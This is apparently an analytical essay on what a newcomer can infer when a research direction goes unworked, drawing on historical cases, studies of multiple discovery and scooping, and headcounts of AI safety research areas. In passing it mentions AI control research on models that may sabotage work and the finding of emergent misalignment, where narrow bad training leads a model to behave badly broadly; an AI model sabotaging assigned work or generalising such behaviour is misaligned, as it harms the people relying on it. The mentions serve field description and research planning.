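Bayesian statisticians took almost 40 years to adopt Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method from physics for drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution, though they had chances to do so sooner. In 1970 *Biometrika*, a leading statistics journal, published a more general version of the main algorithm, but hardly anyone in Bayesian statistics responded. In the early 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and other computer scientists used the method on an early type of neural network, and that didn't prompt Bayesian statisticians to try it either.

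Radford Neal, who helped bring several of these methods into statistics, doesn't believe anyone considered the idea and rejected it. He thinks nobody knew both what the physicists' methods could do and what was holding Bayesian statistics back. If he is right, almost no informed person had turned the idea down, although thousands of able statisticians had worked in the field for decades. A newcomer in 1975 would then have been mistaken to treat their silence as evidence against the idea, because they had never considered it.

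Physicists published a faster version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in 1987. It uses the slope of the distribution to take long, well-aimed steps instead of short random ones. Neal applied it to Bayesian neural networks in 1992 and showed that it was often hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods. He gave talks about it and made it a major theme of his thesis, which became a book, but other statisticians made little use of it until he wrote a review article in 2010. It is now standard in widely used software such as Stan.

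This time many people could have heard of the idea, so ignorance explains less of the 18-year delay. Neal blames incentives. Learning an unfamiliar tool takes effort, and researchers often get more credit for an idea of their own than for extending someone else's better one. So people who knew about the method and didn't use it didn't necessarily think it was bad.

Gallager's error-correcting codes of 1963 seem to have suffered from a shared belief, repeated in textbooks, that Shannon's limit was out of reach. Claude Shannon had proved in 1948 how much information a noisy channel can carry almost without error, but he had not shown how to build a practical code that reaches this limit. Researchers kept publishing variations on another family of codes, despite good evidence that these would never reach it. In the early 1990s a new design, turbo codes, came very close, and a few years later,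 in 1996, MacKay and Neal revived Gallager's codes.

Slow computers probably explain part of the 33-year gap, because decoding takes a lot of calculation. Neal sees no good reason why people didn't investigate sooner. If hundreds of engineers ignored Gallager's codes because they had all read the same mistaken claim that the limit was out of reach, their effective number of independent judgements was close to one.

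These cases show that a good method can go unused for decades in a field full of capable people, but not how often this happens. Neal picked methods that he had worked on and that eventually succeeded, and nobody has a matching list of methods that statisticians were right to ignore in the same years.

### The rush to apply BERT

Research fields pick up some ideas about as fast as a crowd picks up banknotes, as they did with the straightforward applications of BERT. libai, who proposed the three-year rule, thinks most research is like that. He argues that if a typical paper at one of the main language-technology conferences had never appeared, someone else would have published something very similar within a year or two.

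Applying BERT met nearly all the conditions that make a share market efficient. Thousands of people had the skills, anyone could download the model, and adapting it to a new task cost little. A benchmark showed within days whether an attempt had worked, and a good score was usually enough for a publication. Researchers didn't need a patient funder or have to persuade a sceptical field. Bayesian statistics in 1970, by contrast, had no benchmark that could quickly show whether a physicist's algorithm beat the existing ones.

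Neal accepts that such rushes happen but doubts that they show a field working well. Sometimes an idea attracts many papers because it is easy to write about, possibly because it isn't very good. The useful next step may be to try the idea on messy practical problems, which earns less credit than a new theorem. Competition can also lower the quality of the work, as the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found among biologists racing to publish protein structures.

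How much an empty direction should worry a newcomer therefore depends on the work it requires. A direction that needs only a public model and a standard benchmark, and would produce a paper within months, resembles the case in the worked example where an informed person has a 20% chance of taking up a good direction, so ten refusals are strong evidence against it. A direction that needs knowledge from two fields and three years without a publication is closer to the 5% case, where ten refusals should lower a newcomer's confidence only a little.

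## How often would someone else have found the same idea?

The frequency of multiple discovery, where two or more people or teams independently reach the same result, gives an indirect estimate of how many people have already thought of a direction nobody is working on. If most good ideas occur to several people within a few years, others have probably had the newcomer's idea and passed it over, but if most occur to only one person, perhaps nobody else has had it.

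### A list without a total

Famous cases make multiple discovery look normal. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961, and he noticed that scholars had been rediscovering the phenomenon since the early nineteenth century.

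In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy points out that these lists show only that multiple discovery is possible. People often take them to show that ideas are "in the air", so that if Einstein had died as a child, somebody else would have found relativity. But nobody counted the discoveries that a single person made, so the rate is unknown. If Ogburn and Thomas drew their 150 cases from 1,000 discoveries, the rate was 15%, and if they drew them from 100,000, it was 0.15%. The lists also consist mostly of famous discoveries, which may have attracted more rivals than ordinary ones.

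### How often scientists beat one another to a result

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Clancy reports that 63% said they had been scooped at least once in their career, meaning that someone else had published their result first, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that these projects were on average half finished, so he doubles the 1.2% and puts the risk of being scooped at about 2.5% per project.

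The two findings are compatible. If each project has a 2.5% chance of being scooped, a scientist who does 39 projects has a 63% chance of being scooped at least once. So most scientists can have been scooped even if very few ideas have a second person working on them.

Surveys depend on what people remember and notice. The economists Hill and Stein avoided this problem by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to an archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The archive normally keeps the structure hidden until publication, and releases it after a year if the team hasn't published. If two teams upload the same protein while both structures are hidden, neither can have copied the other's. The archive keeps a record of both structures even if the team that was beaten never publishes.

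Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races of this kind among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. About 5% of projects were in a race, and a team that had uploaded its structure had a 2.9% chance of being scooped before it published. This is close to Hagstrom's figure, although the two studies are decades apart and measure different things.

Two other studies that Clancy describes are harder to interpret. Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers used again. In 197 of 3,488 cases (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the same term in the same year. Some of those papers may have shared an author, so Clancy thinks the real rate was probably nearer 2% or 3%.

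Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite in the same brackets, which suggests that both report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or one pair per 2,700 papers. But his method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full. The rate among papers that meet these conditions would be less than one pair per 1,000 if half of all papers meet them, but nearly four pairs per 100 if only one in 100 does. The pairs are therefore better for studying multiple discoveries than for estimating how often they happen.

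Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed much the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications and gets a double-invention rate of 0.02%, even if every decision involved a genuine double invention. Interferences don't include inventors who heard about a rival and never applied.

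### More than half of the big inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, did his own count and got a very different answer. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), he looked at the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found multiple efforts for 105 of them (55%). For 72 (38%), more than one person or team succeeded or nearly did.

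Potter defines an effort broadly. He counts a written description if it includes a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld therefore counts for patenting a kind of transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs tried to patent its own, even though he probably never built one. Potter also counts serious attempts that failed, such as Ostwald's efforts to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. He tried to leave out copies, such as the process for vulcanizing rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after analysing a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But Potter admits that independence is often impossible to establish, and he generally trusted historians who asserted it.

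This breadth explains part of the difference between 55% and 3%. Lilienfeld's patent would not have counted as a race under Hill and Stein's rules, which require both teams to have finished the work.

The answer also depends on how much time is allowed between discoveries. Hill and Stein count only rivals who finish within months of each other, while Potter counts efforts decades apart. If a second inventor has a 2.4% chance of succeeding each year, the chance over 20 years is about 38%, the same as the share of Potter's inventions with more than one success or near-success. The 20 years are only an illustration, because the gaps in his list vary and most people stop trying to invent something once it exists. But the calculation shows that a small yearly chance is consistent with a large share of multiple inventions.

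Potter suspects that importance explains part of the difference. Historic inventions mostly solved problems that many people cared about, but a typical scientific paper doesn't.

### Where the rivals go

In a second study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein tested whether important problems attract more rivals. They estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. To do this, they used facts that biologists could have known in advance, such as the protein's organism and how many papers already mentioned it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the structure in its first three years. The most promising proteins were in races more than 10% of the time, compared with less than 6% for the least promising.

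Biologists also hurried more over promising proteins. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. Teams finished the more promising structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on technical quality.

Work on promising proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell with promise in these groups too, but much less steeply. From the difference, Hill and Stein attribute a drop in quality of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition. Other teams later made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning. A crowded topic can therefore still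 lack careful work, and a newcomer may find a useful gap there without looking for a direction nobody has worked on.

More promising projects seem to attract more competition outside protein research too. Hill and Stein asked researchers to imagine a project with good early results and to estimate the chance that another team was working on something very similar. Some were told that the project would probably appear in a top journal, and others that it would probably appear in a middling one. Among 309 structural biologists, the first group put the chance of a rival at 72% and the second at 57%. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, those in every field tested also thought a rival was more likely for the top-journal project, but the difference was smaller than among the structural biologists.

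For *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. On average, the biologists put their chance of being scooped before publication at 27%, about nine times the measured rate of 3%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the imaginary project was good enough for a top journal. Hill and Stein's 2023 draft gives a risk of about 8% for similar real projects, so the average guess was still about three times too high. Some biologists may also have been counting papers that would only partly overlap with theirs.

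If researchers in other fields make the same mistake, they will overestimate how many people have already had their idea, and read too much into nobody pursuing it. They may also be too afraid of duplicating someone's work. The biologists expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winning one, but the actual difference was 21%.

Hill and Stein warn that promising projects can attract more researchers only if researchers can tell in advance which projects are promising and agree on them. Structural biologists know which protein structures nobody has solved, and they broadly agree on which ones matter. People looking for a new research direction have no such list, so the link between promise and competition may be weaker for them.

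### How long an idea can wait

If a researcher has an idea and drops it, how long will it be before somebody else carries it out? It is hard to observe this directly, because once an idea is public, people who might have rediscovered it learn about it instead. Clancy therefore estimates the wait from the risk of being scooped. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2.5% chance in that year that somebody else publishes it first. If the chance stays the same after the researcher drops the project, the probability that nobody has carried it out after 20 years is

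0.975^20 = 0.60, or 60%.

At 10% a year, Clancy's illustrative figure for an important idea, the probability is 0.9^20, or 12%.

The yearly risk is uncertain because the studies measured different periods. If Hagstrom's scientists spent two years on a typical project, a 2.5% risk per project is only about 1.3% a year, and the chance that the idea is still untouched after 20 years rises to 78%. The 2.9% risk for proteins covers only the wait between uploading a structure and its release, which averages 6.5 months according to Hill and Stein's 2023 draft. At the same pace, the risk over a full year would be about 5.3%.

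Clancy also makes a rough estimate from rejected patent applications. Examiners later used about 14% of a large sample of US patents to reject somebody else's application as not new. Many of those applicants could have narrowed their claims and still received a patent, so he estimates that people reinvent at most 8% of patented inventions within ten years, or about 0.8% a year. He doesn't put much weight on this figure, because some of the applicants were probably adapting a patent they had read, and other inventors found the earlier patent and never applied.

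| Yearly chance that someone else does it | Basis | Still untouched after 10 years | Still untouched after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Rejected patents | 92% | 85% |
| 2.5% | Hagstrom's survey, if projects take a year | 78% | 60% |
| 5.3% | Protein structures | 58% | 34% |
| 10% | Clancy's illustration for important ideas | 35% | 12% |

These figures make the long delays in statistics and coding theory less surprising. MacKay and Neal rediscovered Gallager's error-correcting codes after 33 years. If the chance of rediscovery is 2.5% a year, an idea has a 43% chance of going that long without being rediscovered. At 10% a year, the chance is 3%.

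The calculation treats all ideas alike, which probably makes the wait look too short. An average of 2.5% could mean that every idea has a 2.5% chance of being tried each year, or that one idea in ten has a 25% chance and the other nine have none. In the second case, 90% of ideas would still be untried after 20 years, and nearly all of those would never be tried.

Wars and closed borders stop scientists from reading one another's work, so they provide a rough check on how often others would find the same idea. The first of two cases Clancy describes is the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they grew less alike every year until the war ended. The needs of the war may have pushed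 the two sides towards different subjects, but if scientists would have made the same discoveries independently, the two sides' research should have stayed more alike.

The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for much longer. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and his students developed areas of mathematics that Americans worked on far less than you would expect from the number of American mathematicians. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind.

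Still, Borjas and Doran found that the number of papers in mathematics and the citations to them changed little after the barriers fell. Clancy suggests that the most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or that people on both sides may have found them. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the most-cited Soviet results Americans had also found.

### Ideas that look important only afterwards

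Clancy concludes that an idea that looks important in advance probably has several potential discoverers. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those that turn out to be important but don't look it beforehand. Few people work on them, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else tries.

There may be many such ideas. Hill and Stein had thousands of possible predictors for each protein, but their prediction explained only about 18% of the variation in the papers' citation rank. Biologists know things about a protein that aren't in the database, and citations also depend on who wrote the paper and how well they did the work. Even so, it seems hard to tell in advance which results other scientists will use.

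How often people consider a direction makes a large difference to what a newcomer should infer when nobody has taken it up. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one in five informed people who consider a good direction takes it up. If a good direction has a 10% chance each year of being taken up, somebody considers it about every two years. If the chance is 2.5%, somebody considers it about every eight years. After ten years with no takers, about five people have passed over the first direction and about one has passed over the second. If each direction started with a 10% chance of being good, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to about 4% for the first and about 8% for the second.

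Potter doubts that ideas are at so much risk when their importance is hidden. His list includes things that people wanted at the time, such as a safe lamp for coal miners, and things whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction. More than half the items on the list still had multiple efforts. The rate was roughly the same in all six of his categories, including one made up largely of newly discovered physical phenomena, such as X-rays and the photovoltaic effect.

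He calls this weak evidence because he didn't sort the inventions by whether people recognised their importance in advance. The total could hide a big difference between the two groups. Suppose people recognised the importance of 152 of the 190 inventions in advance. If 99 of those (65%) and only six of the other 38 (16%) had multiple efforts, the total would still be 105.

A list of successful inventions also overrepresents those that many people tried to make, because more attempts make it more likely that someone succeeds and the invention ends up on Wikipedia. The list can't include an idea that one person had, dropped and never wrote down, or an idea that nobody has had yet. Potter's count is good evidence that important inventions usually had more than one potential inventor, but much weaker evidence about how many important ideas people missed.

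When a newcomer sees promise in an empty direction, the chance that someone else has found the same idea depends on who else could have seen that promise. Everyone who used steel knew that it rusted, and according to Potter, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. If an alignment direction offers an obvious answer to a problem the whole field complains about, many people have probably thought of it already.

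## Does a small, young field leave more good directions open?

If alignment has more good directions than teams, some will go unworked no matter how researchers judge them. A newcomer then has less reason to assume that someone has already considered and rejected an unworked direction. How much less depends on how many researchers there are and how they divide themselves among directions.

### Six hundred people, give or take

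*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates how many people work at each. The 67 still active had about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one), up from about 300 in 2022. The fitted growth rate is 21% a year. About 500 more people work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical questions. Technical AI safety also includes work such as computer security, so fewer people work on alignment itself.

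McAleese put each organisation in a single category. On that count, interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network compute, has 122 people. Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, have 100. AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model that may be sabotaging that work, has 11. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goals and decision-making, has eight, down from 18 before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute left technical research in 2024. Several categories have one to five people. Steven Byrnes is the only person listed under the study of how human social instincts work, which aims to build something similar into AI.

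*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) divides the field into about 70 agendas. It estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse engineering neural networks and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, a method for breaking a network's activity into simpler features. Three work on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of what it means for two agents to be aligned. Of the 60 or so agendas with an estimate, 18 have ten people or fewer.

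Published papers are just as unevenly spread across subjects. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model that read every title and abstract classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Nine of those were from 2019 and 999 from 2026, even though the count excludes that year's NeurIPS. Five of the 17 subjects account for 81% of the safety papers. Interpretability had 657 papers, agent foundations had 27, and AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, had two.

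| Area | FTEs (McAleese) | FTEs (Arb Research) | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 100–200 on reverse engineering alone | 657 |
| Multi-agent safety | 11 | 20–25 | 45 |
| AI control | 11 | 5–50 | 9 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | no estimate | 27 |

The counts agree that interpretability is crowded. They disagree about the small areas, which are the ones a newcomer looking for gaps cares about.

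### People the counts don't see

McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess at the number of people in each organisation. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 McAleese had estimated. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up. The 2016 figure, for example, rose from under 50 in the 2022 version to over 100 in the 2025 version. If that happens again, the reader argued, the true number today is 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. But part of the increase comes from a new assumption in the 2025 version that every organisation has always been its present size, which inflates the figures for early years.

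The count also leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than the organisations on the list.

Putting each organisation in one category hides whole teams. McAleese counts 40 people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and puts them all under interpretability. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, including one for control and one for model welfare. Someone who saw only two conference papers on AI welfare might conclude that nobody had thought about it, even though a leading laboratory has a team for it.

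Arb Research used only public information, and laboratories don't publish everything. In the conference figures, the model gave each paper a single subject, so a control paper about monitoring may have been counted under monitoring. That could help explain why the model found nine control papers in eight years while Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work on control from one year. However, many of the 22 are blog posts and reports that never went to a conference.

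Arb Research's review also contained plain mistakes. A commenter pointed out that its entry on neglected approaches to alignment listed three papers under titles that didn't exist, though the links led to real work. Arb Research had used language models to help sort its material. It has since corrected the entry, and warns in the review's *Methodology* that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance.

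The biggest disagreement is about which work to count. In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The few they listed included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has four people in McAleese's table, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals and probably Sequent, a nonprofit that had announced itself the day before. One reply put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred. Both sides were looking at much the same people, but they disagreed about whether research on today's models will carry over to much stronger ones. That determines whether the direction has hundreds of people working on it or almost none.

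Small counts also go out of date quickly. According to *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the start-up Timaeus founded Sequent to pursue a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. One such organisation can start work on several empty directions at once. It can also leave fewer people on other directions, since its founders were already working on alignment.

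### How much can 150 teams cover?

None of these surveys can list the directions that nobody has thought of, so the number of gaps has to come from a model. Say there are 200 possible directions, and the 600 people form 150 teams of four. If each team picks a direction at random, the chance that any one direction stays empty is

(1 − 1/200)^150 = 0.47.

About 94 directions would have nobody working on them, purely by chance.

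Real teams crowd into the same directions, for reasons discussed in a later section. Suppose 120 of the teams choose among 20 popular directions, and the remaining 30 teams choose at random among the other 180. Each of those 180 directions has a (1 − 1/180)^30 = 0.85 chance of staying empty, which leaves about 152 empty directions, or 76% of the total.

| Teams | How they choose | Directions left empty |
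|---|---|---|
| 150 | At random | 47% |
| 150 | 80% crowd into 20 directions | 76% |
| 1,500 | At random | Almost none |
| 1,500 | 80% crowd into 20 directions | 17% |

At 21% a year, the field would take about 12 years to grow tenfold. But growth fills gaps only if some of the new teams choose empty directions. If all 1,350 extra teams joined the 20 popular directions, 76% of all directions would still be empty. This is plausible because many newcomers arrive through fellowships. Research fellowships in AI safety expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of people in McAleese's count. Many are junior researchers who need a mentor, and a mentor can most easily supervise work close to their own.

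The figure of 200 directions is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 150 teams chose at random among 70 directions, about the number of agendas Arb Research lists, 12% of the directions would be empty. With 1,000 directions, 86% would be empty. Anyone can find an empty direction by dividing the field finely enough. For example, "interpretability of small models that play card games" may well be empty even though "interpretability" never will be, but that is unsurprising and is no reason to work on it.

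The model also roughly estimates how many teams have turned an empty direction down. If each team seriously considers five directions and takes one, 150 teams make 600 refusals, or three per direction on average. With the figures from the earlier worked example, three refusals lower the chance that a direction is good from 10% to about 6%. With 1,500 teams, the average would be 30 refusals per direction, which would lower the chance to almost zero.

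So an absence of researchers is weaker evidence in a small field. But the average is misleading for obvious ideas. In the worked example, 20 refusals nearly ruled out the direction, and even a field of 600 could easily supply that many, since 20 people are only about 3% of it.

### More gaps, worse odds

A small, young field may have more good unworked directions, but they may be harder to identify because researchers know less about which directions are good. An experienced chemist can often say why a proposed reaction won't work. Alignment researchers have fewer results to reason from, and they can't yet test their methods on the superintelligent systems that some of them worry about most.

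This example assumes that 10% of directions in both of the table's crowded fields are good, whether or not anyone works on them. In the small field, a newcomer judges a direction correctly 70% of the time. About 15 of the 152 empty directions are good. Roughly 11 of those look promising to the newcomer, but so do 41 bad ones, so an empty direction that looks promising has a 21% chance of being good.

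In the large field, people have learned more, and the newcomer's impression is right 90% of the time. Only 34 directions are empty, and about three of them are good. Those three will probably look promising, but so will about three bad ones, so an empty direction that looks promising has about a 50% chance of being good.

The small field has more good directions left to find, but a newcomer who can pick only one direction still does better in the large field. A funder who can pay for 50 projects might prefer the small field, where backing everything that looks promising would fund about 11 good directions, compared with three in the large field. The comparison is generous to the large field in one respect, because if its 1,500 teams could judge directions as well as the newcomer can, some of them would already have taken the good ones.

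Alignment researchers have changed their minds about where the good directions are. One commenter on Nguyen and Barnett's post recalls an assumption from about five years earlier that building human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, which might also show how to steer it. The commenter thinks large language models have proved this false and left theoretical alignment in a slump. Another commenter replied that ARC's theory is meant for language models, and that many theorists had long expected such models to get this far. The two had seen the same evidence but disagreed about whether theoretical alignment, one of the least-worked areas of the field, deserved so little attention.

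Small fields can also fill a gap quickly. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. By the end of November, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people were working on it and listed 17 pieces of work. As with the rush to apply BERT, people could start at once with existing models and publish within months. The field's small size is a poor explanation if a direction that is this easy to start has gone unworked for two years.

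### What happens to new ideas when a field grows

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found signs that a field explores less widely as it gets bigger. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years when a subject had few new papers with years when it had many.

In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%.

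Chu and Evans also found that the ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger subjects. The correlation between one year's order and the next, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same, rose from 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in those with 100,000. Over the same range, the share of disruptive papers, which later researchers cite without also citing the work they built on, fell from 49% to 13%.

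Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to get through make sense of each new one by relating it to work they already know, so an idea unlike that work is less likely to get published or read. New ideas also compete for attention, and when too many arrive together, none has time to spread from a few enthusiasts to the whole field.

Citations are an imperfect guide to what people work on. If authors have to cite famous papers to get past reviewers, someone exploring a strange new direction will cite them too, and the field will look more uniform than it is. A field's size may also not be what causes people to concentrate on established work. In their *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that small new fields try many approaches, find one that works and then grow because of it. In that case, people concentrate on established work because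 they have learned which approach works, and there is good reason why most of the other directions were abandoned.

Chu and Evans can't rule this out, but they did check whether size matters apart from age. When they compared each subject with itself and allowed for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09. The simple comparison implies an increase of about 0.25, so most of the pattern may come from other differences between subjects and periods. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that when the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% of papers. This change is small, but it suggests that experienced researchers feel the pressure as well as newcomers.

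It is unclear which end of this scale alignment belongs to. With about 1,000 conference papers in 2026, safety looks like one of the small subjects, where new work can still gain attention gradually. But ICLR and ICML accepted nearly 12,000 papers that year, and the reviewers who judge safety papers work in that much larger field. An unusual alignment idea may gain attention more easily on a forum where a few hundred specialists read one another's posts than at a conference. That would fit the small number of conference papers on agent foundations.

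### Most of the new authors are outsiders

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a visible link to a dedicated safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with an available full text did, or 16%. Papers without such a link therefore account for about 85% of the growth. The search probably missed around one affiliation in ten, too few to change this conclusion.

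These outsiders make the field much bigger than a list of organisations suggests, but they enlarge some parts more than others. A university group that studies how to make image classifiers robust can easily write a safety paper on adversarial attacks, and will probably have considered most of the obvious directions nearby. It is much less likely to have considered a question in agent foundations. Far more people than McAleese's 600 have therefore had the chance to notice a gap close to ordinary machine learning, while only a few dozen may have had the chance to notice one in alignment theory.

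The outsiders also use different terms. Arb Research found that some academics write about "steerability" where alignment researchers would say "alignment". A newcomer who searches only for the alignment community's name for an idea, and asks only people at its organisations, could easily conclude that nobody is working on a direction when a university group has worked on it for two years.

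## Why did machine learning turn away from neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s?

Statisticians left Markov chain Monte Carlo alone for decades because hardly any of them had considered it. Neural networks are a harder test of efficient-market reasoning, because machine-learning researchers knew them well. Many had built them in the 1980s and early 1990s, and most then moved on to other methods. In 2000 only a minority still worked on neural networks, yet within 15 years they dominated computer vision. Today almost all leading AI systems, including language models, are neural networks. Anyone who decided in 2000 that neural networks were a bad idea because informed researchers had dropped them was mistaken, though it is less clear that the researchers themselves were mistaken to move on.

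### Networks and their rivals

A neural network consists of many simple units that each compute a number from a weighted sum of their inputs. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the first units take in the brightness of each pixel and the last ten give a probability for each digit. The weights start random. During training, a computer runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the answer. Backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate these adjustments when the network has several layers. Several groups discovered it independently, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular.

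Yann LeCun used backpropagation at Bell Labs to train convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns at every position in an image. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, banks were using his system to process cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. But neural networks did badly on larger and more complicated images.

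Many researchers switched to support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM treats each example as a point in space and finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest gap. This problem has one best solution, which a computer can reliably find. Training a neural network might instead end in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights helps even though a very different set would work much better. In computer vision, researchers usually designed by hand the features to measure in an image, such as the directions of edges, and used the SVM only for the final classification.

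Hinton recalled in an interview, quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, that the newer methods were also easier for a novice to apply and did as well or better on many problems. Statisticians had never been very impressed by neural networks. Cook (2016), in *The big deal about neural networks*, quotes a statistics text that describes their knee-jerk response as "What's the big deal?", since a neural network was just another nonlinear model.

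The two approaches performed about equally well on handwritten digits. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) compared its results with earlier ones on MNIST, a standard set of digit images. All the methods in this table trained on extra, artificially distorted copies of the images.

| Method | Type of distortion | Error |
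|---|---|---|
| SVM | Shifts, rotations and skews | 1.4% |
| LeCun's convolutional network (LeNet-5) | Shifts, rotations and skews | 0.8% |
| Several of LeCun's networks combined | Shifts, rotations and skews | 0.7% |
| Improved SVM | Shifts, rotations and skews | 0.6% |
| Simard's convolutional network | Shifts, rotations and skews | 0.6% |
| Simard's convolutional network | Elastic, imitating an unsteady hand | 0.4% |

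The test set has 10,000 images, so the improved SVM made about 60 mistakes and LeCun's combined networks about 70, a difference small enough to be luck. A researcher who could get the same accuracy with less fiddling had a good reason to choose the SVM.

### How unpopular they became

The best-known evidence of the neglect comes from the same 2003 paper. Simard and colleagues write that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, said that the term "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while the correlation was positive for SVMs, Bayesian networks and variational methods. But the paper gives no figures and cites no document, and Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher, remembers the claim as an inside joke. Even an exact figure wouldn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced, because papers on neural networks may have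 been worse on average by then.

Yoshua Bengio told the podcast *Talking Machines*, in the same interview as Hinton, that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to pressure his students to work on neural networks. They were afraid that conferences would reject their papers. He says this happened quite often, with reviewers objecting that "We don't do neural nets anymore." KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015) places the interview at the 2014 NIPS conference, so he was recalling events from a decade or more earlier, at a time when neural networks had returned to favor.

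The neglect lasted longest in computer vision. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton say the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group around 2011. The stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun thought reviewers had built careers on designing features by hand and disliked a method that learned them.

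Malik wrote in Communications of the ACM that before 2012 mainstream vision researchers didn't believe neural networks could compete with their hand-designed methods. He said he was one of the sceptics, so his account carries more weight than those of the researchers who backed neural networks.

### Who kept going

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had established careers by the late 1990s, so rejections did less harm to their careers than to their students'. As Shleifer and Vishny's model of investment funds would suggest, the people who kept working on neural networks despite slow results were those whose backers were least likely to withdraw support after a bad year.

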